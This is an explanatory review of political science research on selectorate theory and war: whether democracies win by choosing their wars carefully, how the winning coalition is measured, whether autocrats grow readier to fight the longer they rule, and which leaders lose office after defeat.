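In separate research on who wins wars, Reiter and Stam (1998) pointed out in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* that two explanations of democratic success make different predictions. If democracies fight better, they should do well in all their wars, including those that other states start. If they choose their wars carefully, they should do especially well in the ones they start. In a 2002 book covering wars since 1815, Reiter and Stam found that democracies were more likely to win than other states, and found strong support for the careful-choice explanation.

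Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, gives two reasons why democracies choose their wars carefully. The first is the selectorate argument that elected leaders risk their jobs if they start a war and lose it. The second is that elected leaders get better information. Journalists and opposition politicians can attack a bad plan in public, and officers promoted on merit can tell a president what he doesn't want to hear. An autocrat who has promoted generals for loyalty may never learn that his army is in poor shape. Both reasons imply that democracies will win most of the wars they start, so we can't tell from a good winning record which one is responsible.

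*Democratic Victory and War Duration* (Nakao, 2022) lists the results of all 33 interstate wars that democracies fought from 1816 to 2007. Nakao counts a country as a democracy if it scored at least 7 on Polity, a scale of political institutions from −10 to 10.

| Length of war | Won | Drawn | Lost | Turned into another kind of war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
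| 18 months or more | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 23 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 33 |

Democracies won 23 of these wars and lost only 3. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states of all kinds won more than 70% of the wars they started before 1900, but only about a third of those they started since 1945. The two counts cover different sets of wars, since democracies did not start all of Nakao's, but a success rate of about 70% looks more impressive for the recent period than for the nineteenth century.

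Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objected that Reiter and Stam had left out draws. In Nakao's list, democracies won 88% of the wars that ended in victory or defeat, but 77% once the four draws are included. Autocracies fight draws too, so this drop alone doesn't show whether democracies do better. Downes therefore compared the regimes again with draws included, and the advantage of democracies was no longer statistically significant, whether they had started the war or been attacked.

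According to *Butter Versus Guns?* (Biles 2013), a student paper that reviews this literature, Downes also created a third category for states that joined a war after it had begun, and moved many of Reiter and Stam's "targets" into it. A state that joins late can see who is winning, so its victory is weak evidence of how well it resists an attack.

Including draws seems right to me as a test of selectorate theory only if supporters punish a stalemate much as they punish a defeat.

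Elected leaders have some reason to fear losing office over a long, inconclusive war, since it kills people, uses up tax money and makes the government easy for the opposition to criticize.

Vietnam is one of the draws, and Downes used it to examine the decisions behind the statistical results. Lyndon Johnson's senior officials escalated the war even though they knew it was likely to become a long and costly stalemate. Downes argues that domestic politics, if anything, pushed Johnson towards war, because he thought withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of social legislation.

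Reiter replies that Vietnam may be an exception that supports the general rule. In his view, the administration was moderately confident, and the theory allows leaders to fight at worse odds when the cause is popular. Selectorate theory has a similar exception for leaders who would lose office by accepting the settlement on offer. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If elected leaders avoid fighting at poor odds unless peace would hurt them politically, a researcher needs some way to measure how much it would hurt them before looking at what they did.

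Reiter also examines Poland's war with Soviet Russia in 1920 and Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982. He finds that each decision to attack was popular and had the opposition's approval. He concedes that his argument about information has limits, because Israeli ministers relied too uncritically on their generals before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, and governments that plan a surprise attack can't debate it openly first.

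Some critics want to reclassify the Israeli victories of 1956 and 1982 as draws because they brought little lasting benefit. Reiter prefers to judge a war by which side came closer to its military goals by the end of the fighting. He points out that a standard based on lasting benefit would also reclassify many autocratic victories as defeats, including Germany's conquest of France in 1940 and Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990.

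Desch reviewed major wars since 1815 and concluded that "regime type hardly matters" for who wins. Biles reports two of his objections. Democracies often won alongside autocratic allies that supplied most of the troops, and in some wars the winning side had more than twice the loser's strength on certain measures. The second objection is a problem for the claim that democracies fight better, but less so for the claim that they pick weaker opponents, because a careful leader would look for a large advantage in strength.

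### More effort or more allies?

Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015), in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, propose that democracies win because they have more allies fighting with them. They studied wars and lesser military disputes between 1816 and 2000, and found that democracies fight alongside larger and more powerful groups of allies, and that states with more allies are more likely to win. Controlling for the size of the alliance removed most of the apparent effect of democracy on victory, and in some versions of the analysis all of it.

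This finding is compatible with careful target selection. An elected leader who needs to be almost certain of victory might wait until enough allies have agreed to help. Democracy would then still contribute to the victory by way of the allies, and a statistical control for allies would hide its effect. Graham and colleagues also suggest that democracies' war aims are easier to share among the victors without reducing what each receives. This idea is close to selectorate theory's distinction between public and private goods.

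Direct evidence is mixed for the claim that democracies win by spending more of their own resources. Researchers usually measure effort by the share of national income spent on defence and the share of the population in the armed forces. Biles describes a 2007 study by Benjamin Goldsmith, covering 1886 to 1997, which found that democracies made a greater effort in war. Reiter and Stam had found no significant difference on either measure. Goldsmith thought the disagreement might come from the data, since he used estimates of national income while they used industrial figures as a substitute. Biles notes that this can't explain why the results for military manpower also differ.

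The 2004 finding covered only wars that had failed to end quickly. A democracy might enter a war with modest forces because it expects an easy victory, then add more when the victory doesn't come. A study that averages over whole wars could miss this increase.

### Why long wars go badly

Democracies win a smaller share of long wars than of short ones, which is odd if they try harder as a war drags on. In Nakao's list, they won 20 of the 26 wars that lasted less than 18 months but only 3 of the 7 that lasted longer. Seven wars is a small sample, and even if length made no difference, democracies would win three or fewer of them by chance about one time in ten. But Scott Bennett and Allan Stam had reported a similar pattern in 1998, using a statistical model of wars between 1816 and 1990. Democracies had the advantage at first, and it passed to autocracies after roughly 18 months.

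Careful selection could produce this pattern by itself. A democracy that planned a quick victory and is still fighting two years later has probably misjudged its opponent. Nakao models this as a series of battles between a democracy and an autocracy, neither of which knows which side is stronger. Inconclusive battles are more likely if the democracy is weaker than it hoped, so each one makes it less confident.

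Suppose the democracy starts with a 0.8 chance of being the stronger side, or odds of 4 to 1. The chance that a battle is inconclusive is 0.5 if the democracy is stronger and 0.8 if it is weaker, so each inconclusive battle multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After three such battles, the chance that the democracy is stronger is just below one half, and after six it is about 0.19. At some point the democracy does better to give up. The autocracy can foresee this, so it has more reason to hold on.

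Nakao then adds two other mechanisms. In the first, citizens punish a leader who abandons the aims of the war too soon, so the leader keeps fighting and accepts a bad settlement only after public support has worn away. In the second, soldiers become less willing to carry out dangerous missions as the prospects get worse, which makes the army less effective. The second mechanism could explain how a democracy might spend more on a long war and still do worse in it.

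Both mechanisms give democracies a reason to prefer fast, decisive campaigns. Autocracies have mixed incentives, because a slow war of attrition is expensive but wears down a democratic opponent. Since the two mechanisms predict the same strategies, evidence about strategy can't distinguish between them. In the version of the paper published online in 2025, Nakao concludes that both may be at work.

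### Is it the size of the coalition?

Even if democracies do choose weaker opponents, the reason may not be W, the size of the winning coalition. The original measure of W was based on a country's political institutions, not a count of supporters. A country got one point for having a civilian government, one for some competition in choosing the chief executive, one if that office was open to people outside a ruling family, and one for fully competitive political participation. Its W score was the total divided by four. Most of these items came from Polity, and the information about military governments came from a dataset by Arthur Banks.

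W could therefore take only five values, and the measure of S only three. The authors called these measures "crude and primitive". The resulting scores also had a correlation of 0.8 with standard democracy scores, which is unsurprising because they share some components. To show that W matters independently of democracy, a researcher has to compare countries that are about equally democratic but have different values of W.

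*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that the regressions in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) had not controlled for democracy as intended. They included only the part of each country's democracy score that W and S did not predict. That remainder is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the regressions attributed to W any effect that either W or democracy could explain. Clarke and Stone proved that the estimate for W is the same as if the regressions had left democracy out.

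Clarke and Stone's example of national savings shows how large the error could be. The book reported that moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised savings by 12.64 percentage points. Its authors had treated national income the same way as democracy. W's correlation with income had added 23.04 points to the estimate, and its correlation with democracy had subtracted 7.82. After Clarke and Stone removed both effects, the estimate was −2.58, not statistically different from zero.

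Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results. In 28 the effect was no longer significant, and in another 5 it was significant in the opposite direction. Most of the outcomes, such as taxes, school spending, life expectancy and corruption, had nothing to do with fighting. But the book also treated peace as a public good, and the estimated effect of W on war changed sign when Clarke and Stone corrected the method. That result concerns whether a country is at war, not whether it picks weak opponents or tries hard to beat them. Clarke and Stone did not rerun the 2004 tests.

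Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion that W has little effect. In new tests that controlled for the other parts of democracy, W had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of them, it explained more than the other parts of democracy did.

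The estimated effect of W, the size of the winning coalition, depends heavily on what researchers control for. A democracy score that shares components with W will absorb part of W's effect, which favours the critics. Researchers can avoid this by separating the components, but they must then decide which ones belong to coalition size and which belong to the rest of democracy. Competition for executive office, for instance, could reasonably count as either.

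According to *Chapter 6 Selectorate theory (Week 8)*, a critical study by Kennedy in 2009 examined how W, and W as a share of S, relate to leaders' survival in office. The study is relevant to the argument about war because the theory derives leaders' choices from their fear of removal, but the study doesn't test those choices.

The measurement problem is worst for autocracies. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts where no working rules govern how one leader replaces another. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, who developed the theory, had to rely on conversations with specialists in their 2004 article to estimate how many supporters the ruler of North Korea needed.

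In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built one of two newer measures of W, using V-Dem's data on political institutions. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type on how well each accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally did best, even among autocracies alone, but they did not test it on war.

In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 experts on which social groups kept each regime in power and how large those groups were. Their data cover about 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Experts chose among five size ranges, from about 1% of the population or less to more than 30%, and a statistical model turned the answers into a continuous score. Democracies average 1.4 and autocracies −0.6, but autocracies vary widely. Some military governments in nineteenth-century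 Bolivia score below −2, while China in the 2000s scores about 1.7, slightly above the median democracy.

Knutsen and colleagues' score counts groups whose withdrawal of support would endanger the regime, meaning the rules by which a country chooses its leaders, whereas W counts the supporters a particular leader needs to stay in office. The Chinese Communist Party may depend on tens of millions of people while its general secretary depends on a few hundred officials and officers. China's score therefore does not imply that, under selectorate theory, its leaders should choose their wars about as carefully as elected leaders do.

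Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer. This need not contradict the claim that small coalitions keep leaders safe, because a democracy can replace its leader every four years and remain the same regime. Knutsen and colleagues have also used the data to study whether business elites make regimes more or less warlike, but that question concerns who the supporters are rather than how many there are.

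Most of the evidence that the size of the winning coalition (W) has an effect of its own comes from research on what governments provide. On war, the 2004 tests support the theory but can't easily separate W from other features of democracy. Goldsmith tried to separate them in a study of military effort and, according to Biles, found little support for an effect of W. Political competition and limits on the executive's power explained the extra effort better.

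### The 2026 war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Both attackers are democracies, and together they were far stronger than Iran, especially in the air. They had also bombed Iran in June 2025, so their leaders had recent evidence of how well its air defences worked. Selectorate theory predicts that elected leaders will choose opponents like Iran.

The case adds little support to the theory, though, because the United States is stronger than almost any country it could fight. A president who picked opponents at random would usually pick a weaker one. Autocrats attack weaker neighbours too, as Vladimir Putin did when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. A single war can't show whether elections made a difference. A researcher would also need to know which other wars American and Israeli leaders had considered and rejected, and how autocrats with similar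 forces behave.

Another explanation for the choice of target is preventive war. American and Israeli leaders had long described Iran's nuclear programme as a growing danger, and a government can have that motive for war whether or not it faces elections.

A weak opponent does not guarantee the kind of success that keeps a leader in office. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam but did not win. Bombing can destroy missile sites quickly, but it may not force a government to give up its nuclear ambitions, and voters may judge the war by whether it does. The war would be a better test of the theory if records showed what the leaders expected before they attacked, as the Johnson administration's records do for Vietnam. Evidence that they had waited until they were confident, and had worried about losing office if the war failed, would support the theory much more than the imbalance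 of forces does. Evidence that they had expected a stalemate and attacked anyway would count against it, unless they also believed they would lose office by holding back.

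## Do autocrats become readier to fight the longer they rule?

The selectorate models discussed so far don't account for how long a leader has ruled. Two dictators with equally small coalitions should therefore make the same choices about war, even if one took power last month and the other decades ago. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, drop this assumption and argue that dictators start more foreign disputes as they become more secure in office. A new dictator, they argue, is about as vulnerable to losing office as an elected leader and just as wary of disputes. Elected leaders never become much safer, so they should stay cautious.

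### Why supporters grow more loyal

In the original theory, new leaders find out at once which supporters they like and rebuild the coalition around them. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2025), in *Political Life Cycles*, make this process gradual. A leader comes to power with help from anyone who offers it and learns over time whom to trust. Supporters all act like friends, and the leader assures each of them that their place is safe until removing them. Kim Jong Un removed his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power, about a year after consolidating his own position. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two had left by the end of the year and four more left in 1960.

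Supporters who survive these reshuffles can be increasingly confident that the leader likes them. Suppose that a leader would like a proportion α₀ of the selectorate. In each period, he or she has a probability q of recognising each disliked supporter, and replaces the ones recognised. After t periods, the proportion of the coalition that the leader likes is

α = α₀ / (α₀ + (1 − α₀)(1 − q)^t),

and each supporter's chance of keeping a place in the next reshuffle is ρ = 1 − q(1 − α). Both approach 1 as t grows. Valenzuela Correa and Smith set α₀ equal to W/S, on the reasoning that a leader who needs few supporters can be choosier about friends.

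If q is 0.5 and the leader needs 5% of the selectorate, a supporter's chance of keeping a place in the winning coalition rises from 0.53 under a new leader to 0.99 after ten periods. If the leader needs 50%, it rises from 0.75 to almost 1.

### From loyalty to disputes

The war version of the model repeats the same sequence in every period.

1. A chance to start a dispute may come up, and the leader takes it or leaves it.
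2. The leader divides the country's resources, R, between public goods (g), private goods for each supporter (z) and diplomatic or military effort (m).
3. The supporters see how any dispute turned out, and how the leader performed on everything else.
4. They keep the leader or choose a new one.
5. A leader who survives learns more about the supporters and replaces those he or she dislikes.
6. The leader pays private goods to whoever is in the coalition by then.

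The budget constraint is pg + Wz + m ≤ R, where p is the price of public goods. Private goods cost Wz because the leader has to pay every supporter.

The leader hands out private goods last, so supporters must decide whether to back the leader before they know if they will get any. They discount these goods by ρ, their chance of still being in the coalition. If they choose a new leader, the learning starts again and ρ falls back to its original level.

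In the model, the benefit of each kind of spending grows with its square root. A leader who divides the peacetime budget optimally gives each supporter an expected reward of √(R/p + Rρ²/W). Time in office affects this reward only through ρ²/W, which is large when W is small. During a dispute, the leader spends a fraction 1/(1 + 1/p + ρ²/W) of the budget on effort, which shrinks as ρ rises.

The table shows the results when R is 1, p is 0.25 and W is a fraction of the selectorate.

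| | W = 0.05, new leader | W = 0.05, after ten periods | W = 0.5, new leader | W = 0.5, after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's chance of keeping a place | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reward above what a new leader offers | 0 | 1.78 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Share of budget spent on a dispute | 10% | 4% | 16% | 14% |

With time in office, the autocrat's advantage over a challenger grows about ten times as much as the elected leader's. Long rule also cuts the autocrat's effort in a dispute by more than half, because supporters who are sure of their private goods would rather receive the money than see it spent on the dispute.

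A dispute is dangerous for a leader because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose a new leader, whether elected or autocratic, has about a 90% chance of surviving a peaceful period. Suppose also that a dispute leaves supporters no better or worse off on average, but doubles the variance in the leader's performance. The dispute then raises a new leader's risk of losing office from 10% to 18%. After ten periods in office, it raises an elected leader's risk from 7% to 15%, but an autocrat's only from 0.1% to 1.5%.

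In the model, each leader also has some private interest in the issue, such as ambition or a grudge, because safety alone doesn't give the autocrat a motive to fight. A leader starts a dispute if that interest outweighs the added risk of losing office. If holding office is worth 100 to a leader, a new leader needs a private gain of about 8 to start the dispute, while the established autocrat needs only about 1.4.

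The argument depends on new autocrats already being fairly safe. With these numbers, extra security makes a dispute less risky only for leaders who have at least an 88% chance of surviving a peaceful period. A leader with an even chance loses nothing from the extra variance a dispute brings, and a leader with a lower chance benefits from it and may gamble for resurrection. As a leader's chance rises from 50% to 88%, the leader has more to lose from a dispute and should become more cautious. Valenzuela Correa and Smith treat the safe case as typical because most leaders survive most months.

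### Begin, Eden and Saddam Hussein

Valenzuela Correa and Smith illustrate the risks with three leaders. In June 1981, three weeks before an election, the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin ordered an air strike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear facility. His party then won about 10,000 more votes than its nearest rival. Anthony Eden had been Britain's prime minister for only 18 months when he tried to retake the Suez Canal in 1956, and he resigned after the attempt failed. Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for about a decade when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and he stayed in office after his defeat there.

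Saddam's survival is the case that fits the new theory best. The cases of Begin and Eden show that disputes can help or hurt an elected leader, but the original theory implied that too. Begin's margin was so narrow that the raid could have decided the election, but so could almost any other part of the campaign. Eden gave ill health as his reason for resigning.

### What happened in 178 countries

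Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the theory with monthly data on leaders in 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, matched with records of militarised disputes, which range from threats to full wars. The records show which states began a dispute, which were its original targets and which joined later. Like the 2004 tests, this one used democracy as a stand-in for a large coalition, so it can't isolate the effect of W.

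New leaders of both kinds started disputes at similar rates, as the theory predicts. The estimates imply the following changes in the odds between a leader's first day in office and the end of the tenth year.

| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a dispute | +43% | −26% |
| Starting a dispute that turned violent | +68% | −43% |
| Being the original target of a dispute | +1% | −7% |
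| Any involvement, including joining late | +21% | −12% |

The pattern is clearest for starting disputes, the decision a leader controls most. It is weaker in the last row, which adds joining disputes and being a target. The pattern for starting disputes also appears in a smaller sample from 1961 to 2014, when the analysis accounts for income, population and economic growth.

The theory predicts little change in democracies, so it does not explain why elected leaders start disputes less often the longer they are in office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith suggest that leaders deal first with the issues they care about most, but autocrats would presumably do the same. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the fall in democracies almost vanished, perhaps because the democracies that keep leaders for ten years are also ones that start few disputes. The rise among autocrats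 remained. Ten years in office added about 0.3 percentage points to an autocrat's chance of starting a dispute in a given month, or between three and four points over a year.

The theory did worse at predicting which states are targeted. If established autocrats put less effort into disputes, other states should find them more attractive to challenge, but the odds of being a target hardly changed with time in office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith didn't measure effort directly, so this unfavourable result is the only evidence on the theory's claim about effort.

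Another effect of time in office may be hiding the one they predict. Binghamton University describes research by Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford on what they call the turnover trap, in which foreign rivals are tempted to press a weak new leader for concessions, even at the risk of a conflict neither side wants. If rivals test new leaders to win concessions and later challenge established autocrats because they expect little resistance, the two effects could cancel out.

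### Does the danger peak in the middle?

*Autocratic political cycle and international conflict* (Bak 2020) divides an autocrat's rule into an early power struggle, a period of consolidation and a final period of declining power. Bak found that autocrats became significantly more likely to start crises during their early years, and then moderately less likely. The life-cycle model explains only the initial rise, because supporters' loyalty never declines in the model.

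Valenzuela Correa and Smith allowed for a curve of this kind, and their estimates fit Bak's account better than a steady increase. The published graphs stop at year ten, but the estimates imply that an autocrat's odds of starting a dispute peak in about year eleven and return to their starting level after about 24 years. Comparing each country only with itself puts the peak in about year eight and the return after about 18 years. Few leaders last that long, so the later part of the curve is uncertain. Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, is past the peak on both estimates.

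A decline could fit the model if old or sick rulers can no longer promise their supporters a long future of private goods. Supporters would then have less reason to stay loyal, and a ruler in his thirtieth year might be as vulnerable to removal as one in his first. A ruler may also have no disputes left that are worth starting.

*Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans 2003) supports the link between safety and conflict more directly. It examined more than 1,300 leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that those with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start an international crisis as those with a high risk. This fits the idea that secure autocrats are readier to fight, and counts against the idea that desperate leaders often "gamble for resurrection" by starting conflicts to stay in office.

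But Chiozza and Goemans also found that time in office made leaders more likely to start a crisis even after they accounted for the risk of losing office. In the life-cycle model, long rule leads to disputes only by making the leader safer, so no such effect should remain. Their estimate of the risk may have been too rough to fully capture how safe leaders were. Otherwise, long-serving leaders have another reason to start crises, such as greater confidence in their own judgement.

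### Are long survivors different from the start?

Autocrats who last ten years in power might have been readier to fight from the beginning than those who lost office sooner. Suppose that half of new autocrats are hawks, who start a dispute in 20% of years, and half are doves, who do so in 10%. If 5% of hawks and 15% of doves lose office each year, three-quarters of those left after ten years will be hawks. The average rate will have risen from 15% to 17.5%, although no leader has become readier to fight.

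That is an increase of about a fifth in the odds, less than half the 43% increase in the data, and it required a large difference in survival. So this kind of selection could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

Hawks might last longer because disputes help them keep power. UC Davis' *Leaders Who Fight Others Stay in Power Longer* reports a study of 648 leaders in which starting disputes lengthened time in office, most of all for non-democratic leaders. The life-cycle model instead implies that hawks enter more disputes that damage their chances of survival. If so, hawks lose power early, and the true effect of long rule on readiness to fight is larger than the estimates suggest.

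Comparing countries with themselves doesn't solve this problem, because a country can have a dove in one decade and a hawk in the next. A better test would compare each leader with his or her own earlier years. Melnick and colleagues tested the domestic half of the theory in 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, and found that leaders provided fewer public goods and allowed fewer freedoms the longer they ruled. When they compared leaders only with themselves, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant, but the others did not. Leaders in the data served only about four years on average, which leaves little change to measure. The original effects were also small. Going from the first to the tenth year in office lowered the total rewards a leader provided by 13% of a standard deviation, while going from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one raised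 them by about one standard deviation.

The type of autocracy could matter too. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader to account over war, but that insiders in personalist regimes, where power belongs to one ruler, cannot do so effectively. If personalist rulers both last longer and fight more, they will be overrepresented among long-serving autocrats.

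Leaders also get older in office, and the evidence on age is mixed. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, which covers 1875 to 2002, reports that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, but that the reverse held in personalist regimes. In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) used close elections between older and younger candidates as a natural experiment, since chance largely decides who wins them. Countries fought much less after the older candidate won. The effect was larger in well-established democracies, but this method can't measure how age affects dictators.

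Time in office is only a rough guide to how far a leader has consolidated power. Koga studied military purges under 438 dictators from 1969 to 2003 in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. She argues that dictators purge when a recent coup or coup attempt has left the elite temporarily unable to organise against them. On this view, dictators may know from the start whom they distrust and wait for a chance to act. The life-cycle model can accommodate this, because its equations stay the same if q is the chance of an opportunity to replace someone rather than the chance of recognising an enemy. But that opportunity may come in the first month or the tenth year. Baturo and Olar also point out that autocrats dismiss some people because of old age or on a whim, so not every dismissal is a step towards a more loyal coalition.

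Saddam Hussein purged his party's leadership within days of becoming president in July 1979, and invaded Iran 14 months later. If autocrats become readier to fight the longer they rule, he should still have been cautious, but he had already removed many of the people most likely to turn on him.

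## Which leaders lose office when they lose a war?

Saddam Hussein kept power after his defeat in Kuwait, but Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of his army's surrender to Britain in the Falkland Islands in June 1982. According to selectorate theory, defeat is most dangerous for leaders who need many supporters. Both men depended on small winning coalitions, so the theory implies that both should have survived. Debs and Goemans expect roughly the opposite, that autocrats' hold on office depends more on how a war turns out than democratic leaders' does. Statistical studies of the question go back to the early 1990s, and their results depend a good deal on which leaders the researchers compared.

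### Regimes and leaders after war

Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller found in *War and the Fate of Regimes* (1992) that violent regime changes were more likely after a defeat and after a costly war. But a leader can lose office while the regime survives. Anthony Eden resigned after Suez, yet his party stayed in government and won the next election. Counting only violent regime changes therefore misses most cases in which democracies punish their leaders, including Eden's.

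In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson estimated how long individual leaders stayed in office after their states entered a war. Their data covered wars fought between 1816 and 1975. They used a Weibull model, in which the baseline hazard (the risk of losing office at a given time) is proportional to t^(k − 1), where t is time since the war began and k is estimated from the data. If k is below 1, leaders become safer as time passes. With k = 0.5, for example, the hazard halves whenever t quadruples.

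Defeat and heavy losses made leaders of every type more likely to lose office. A long time in office before the war protected authoritarian leaders much more than democratic ones. Authoritarian leaders also tended to go to war later in their time in office, which fits the life-cycle model Valenzuela Correa and Smith proposed thirty years later.

### Why the leaders who stayed at peace matter

Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson concluded that leaders who take their countries to war put their own jobs at risk. It's hard to establish that by studying only leaders who went to war, because the gap between winners and losers doesn't show how either group compares with leaders who stayed at peace. Suppose that 40% of defeated leaders lose office within two years, against 20% of victorious ones. If 20% of leaders who stay at peace also lose office, defeat doubles the risk and victory doesn't reduce it,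 so a leader who cares only about keeping office has nothing to gain from fighting. If 40% of leaders who stay at peace lose office, defeat adds no risk and victory halves it, so the same leader should fight whatever the odds of winning.

Chiozza and Goemans added the missing leaders in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004). In the subtitle, they ask whether war is still "ex post inefficient", meaning worse for both sides than a settlement, as it is in the bargaining model. War may not be inefficient for a leader if winning makes him or her safer in office than any peaceful settlement would. They found little sign that victory had this effect.

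Debs and Goemans studied 1,860 leaders who held office between 1919 and 2003. For autocrats, defeat multiplied the hazard of losing office by about 2.3, while victory cut it to about 7% of the peacetime rate. Neither outcome significantly changed the hazard for elected leaders.

To illustrate these ratios, the table shows the chance that each leader is still in office after three years. The calculation uses invented peacetime risks of losing office, 10% a year for an autocrat and 25% a year for an elected leader. It also assumes that the effect of a war lasts for all three years, and it treats the insignificant effects on elected leaders as zero.

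| | Stayed at peace | Won a war | Lost a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 73% | 98% | 46% |
| Elected leader | 42% | 42% | 42% |

An elected leader who never fights is slightly more likely to be out of office after three years than an autocrat who has lost a war. Elected leaders often lose office because of recessions, scandals, term limits and voters who want a change. British voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, two months after victory in Europe, and George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 but lost the election of 1992. In a study that covers only wartime leaders, such losses make democracies look quick to punish leaders for war. But a leader deciding whether to fight should care how much the war's outcome changes the chance of staying in office. In the table, the outcome changes an autocrat's chance by 52 percentage points and has no effect on an elected leader's.

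### Does victory help?

The two studies that include peacetime leaders disagree about whether victory helps leaders stay in office, which affects whether autocrats have a reason to start wars. Using the numbers in the table, an autocrat who wanted only to be in office three years later should fight whenever the chance of winning was above about 52%. If victory brings no benefit, as the 2004 results suggest, the autocrat's chance of still being in office after winning is 73%, the same as in peace. Fighting would then not improve that chance however likely victory was, so an autocrat who fights must want something from the war other than staying in office.

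The size of the 2010 estimate is open to some doubt. A ratio of 7% means that one victorious autocrat fell for about every 14 who would have fallen at the peacetime rate. A second removal would have doubled the ratio but still left it low, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact figure.

Leaders who win wars may also stay in office for reasons other than the victory itself. Autocrats who win probably have more competent armies and better-organised governments than those who lose, and either could protect them from rivals at home. The same problem arises in democracies. Margaret Thatcher won a landslide in 1983, a year after the Falklands War, and many people attributed it to the victory. The political scientists David Sanders, Hugh Ward and David Marsh argued that the improving economy explained most of her recovery in popularity.

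### How different are democracies and autocracies?

The effect is significant for autocrats and insignificant for elected leaders, but the difference between the two was only weakly significant when Debs and Goemans tested it directly, with p-values below 0.08 and 0.10. If regime type made no difference, chance alone would still produce gaps at least that large up to 8 or 10 times in 100.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that defeat multiplies the hazard of losing office by 2.3 for autocrats, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.1, and by 1.2 for elected leaders, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.9. Only the effect on autocrats is statistically significant, because only its interval excludes 1. But the interval for elected leaders also contains 2.3, so defeat could be just as dangerous for them. The real gap between the two groups is better established than the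 one in this example, though it falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### The selection objection

A more serious objection from defenders of selectorate theory is that elected leaders will avoid wars they might lose if they expect voters to punish a defeat. The few who do lose will mostly be leaders who had little to fear from voters, so researchers will see hardly any punishment even though the threat of it influenced leaders' decisions.

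The bias could be large. Suppose elected leaders have a 25% chance of losing office in a year of peace. Defeat in a war would raise this to 30% for the half who have safe majorities and to 75% for the other half, who are exposed. The safe leaders fight 40 wars with a 60% chance of winning each, and lose 16. The exposed leaders fight only when they have a 95% chance of winning, and lose one war out of 20. The average risk among the 17 defeated leaders is then about 33%, not far above the rate in peace. If defeats had been spread randomly across all the leaders, the average would have been about 52.5%.

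Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson found that democratic leaders choose wars with a lower risk of defeat, as the objection requires. Better information could explain this just as well as fear of voters.

One reply is that selection should also hide the punishment of autocrats, because an autocrat who expects to fall after a defeat has as much reason to avoid a risky war as a prime minister does. Yet the effect of defeat on autocrats is clear in the data, and if the most endangered autocrats avoided risky wars, the true effect is larger than 2.3.

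Autocrats may be less selective than democratic leaders about which wars they fight. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found in 2004 that leaders with small coalitions paid little attention to their odds of winning. Selectorate theory explains this by their ability to stay in office after a defeat, but the estimates of Debs and Goemans suggest that many can't. Bad information from their generals could explain why autocrats fight wars that endanger them, but that is a different explanation from the theory's.

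Another reply is to look at countries that were attacked, whose leaders had less choice about fighting. But there are few cases to study, since democracies lost only three of the wars in Nakao's list. If three defeated leaders each had the usual 25% chance of losing office within a year, we would expect 0.75 removals. If defeat doubled the risk, we would expect 1.5. No statistical method can reliably tell those apart with so few cases. A study of leaders will count the cases somewhat differently, but it will still include few democratic defeats.

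The selection objection largely succeeds against the claim that elected leaders have nothing to fear from defeat, because the data contain few defeats and those came from leaders who had chosen to run the risk. The objection does not answer the evidence against the claim that autocrats can lose wars safely, which must be wrong for many of them. A theory of leaders and war needs to distinguish autocrats like Galtieri, who lost office after the Falklands War, from those like Saddam Hussein, who kept it after the 1991 Gulf War.

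### Who gets the blame

None of these estimates separates leaders who lost a war they started from leaders who lost one they inherited. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls a leader culpable if he or she was in office when the war began, or came to power during it and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Lyndon Johnson was culpable for the American war in Vietnam, and his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, would have been too if he had won the 1968 election. Richard Nixon was not culpable, because he came from the other party.

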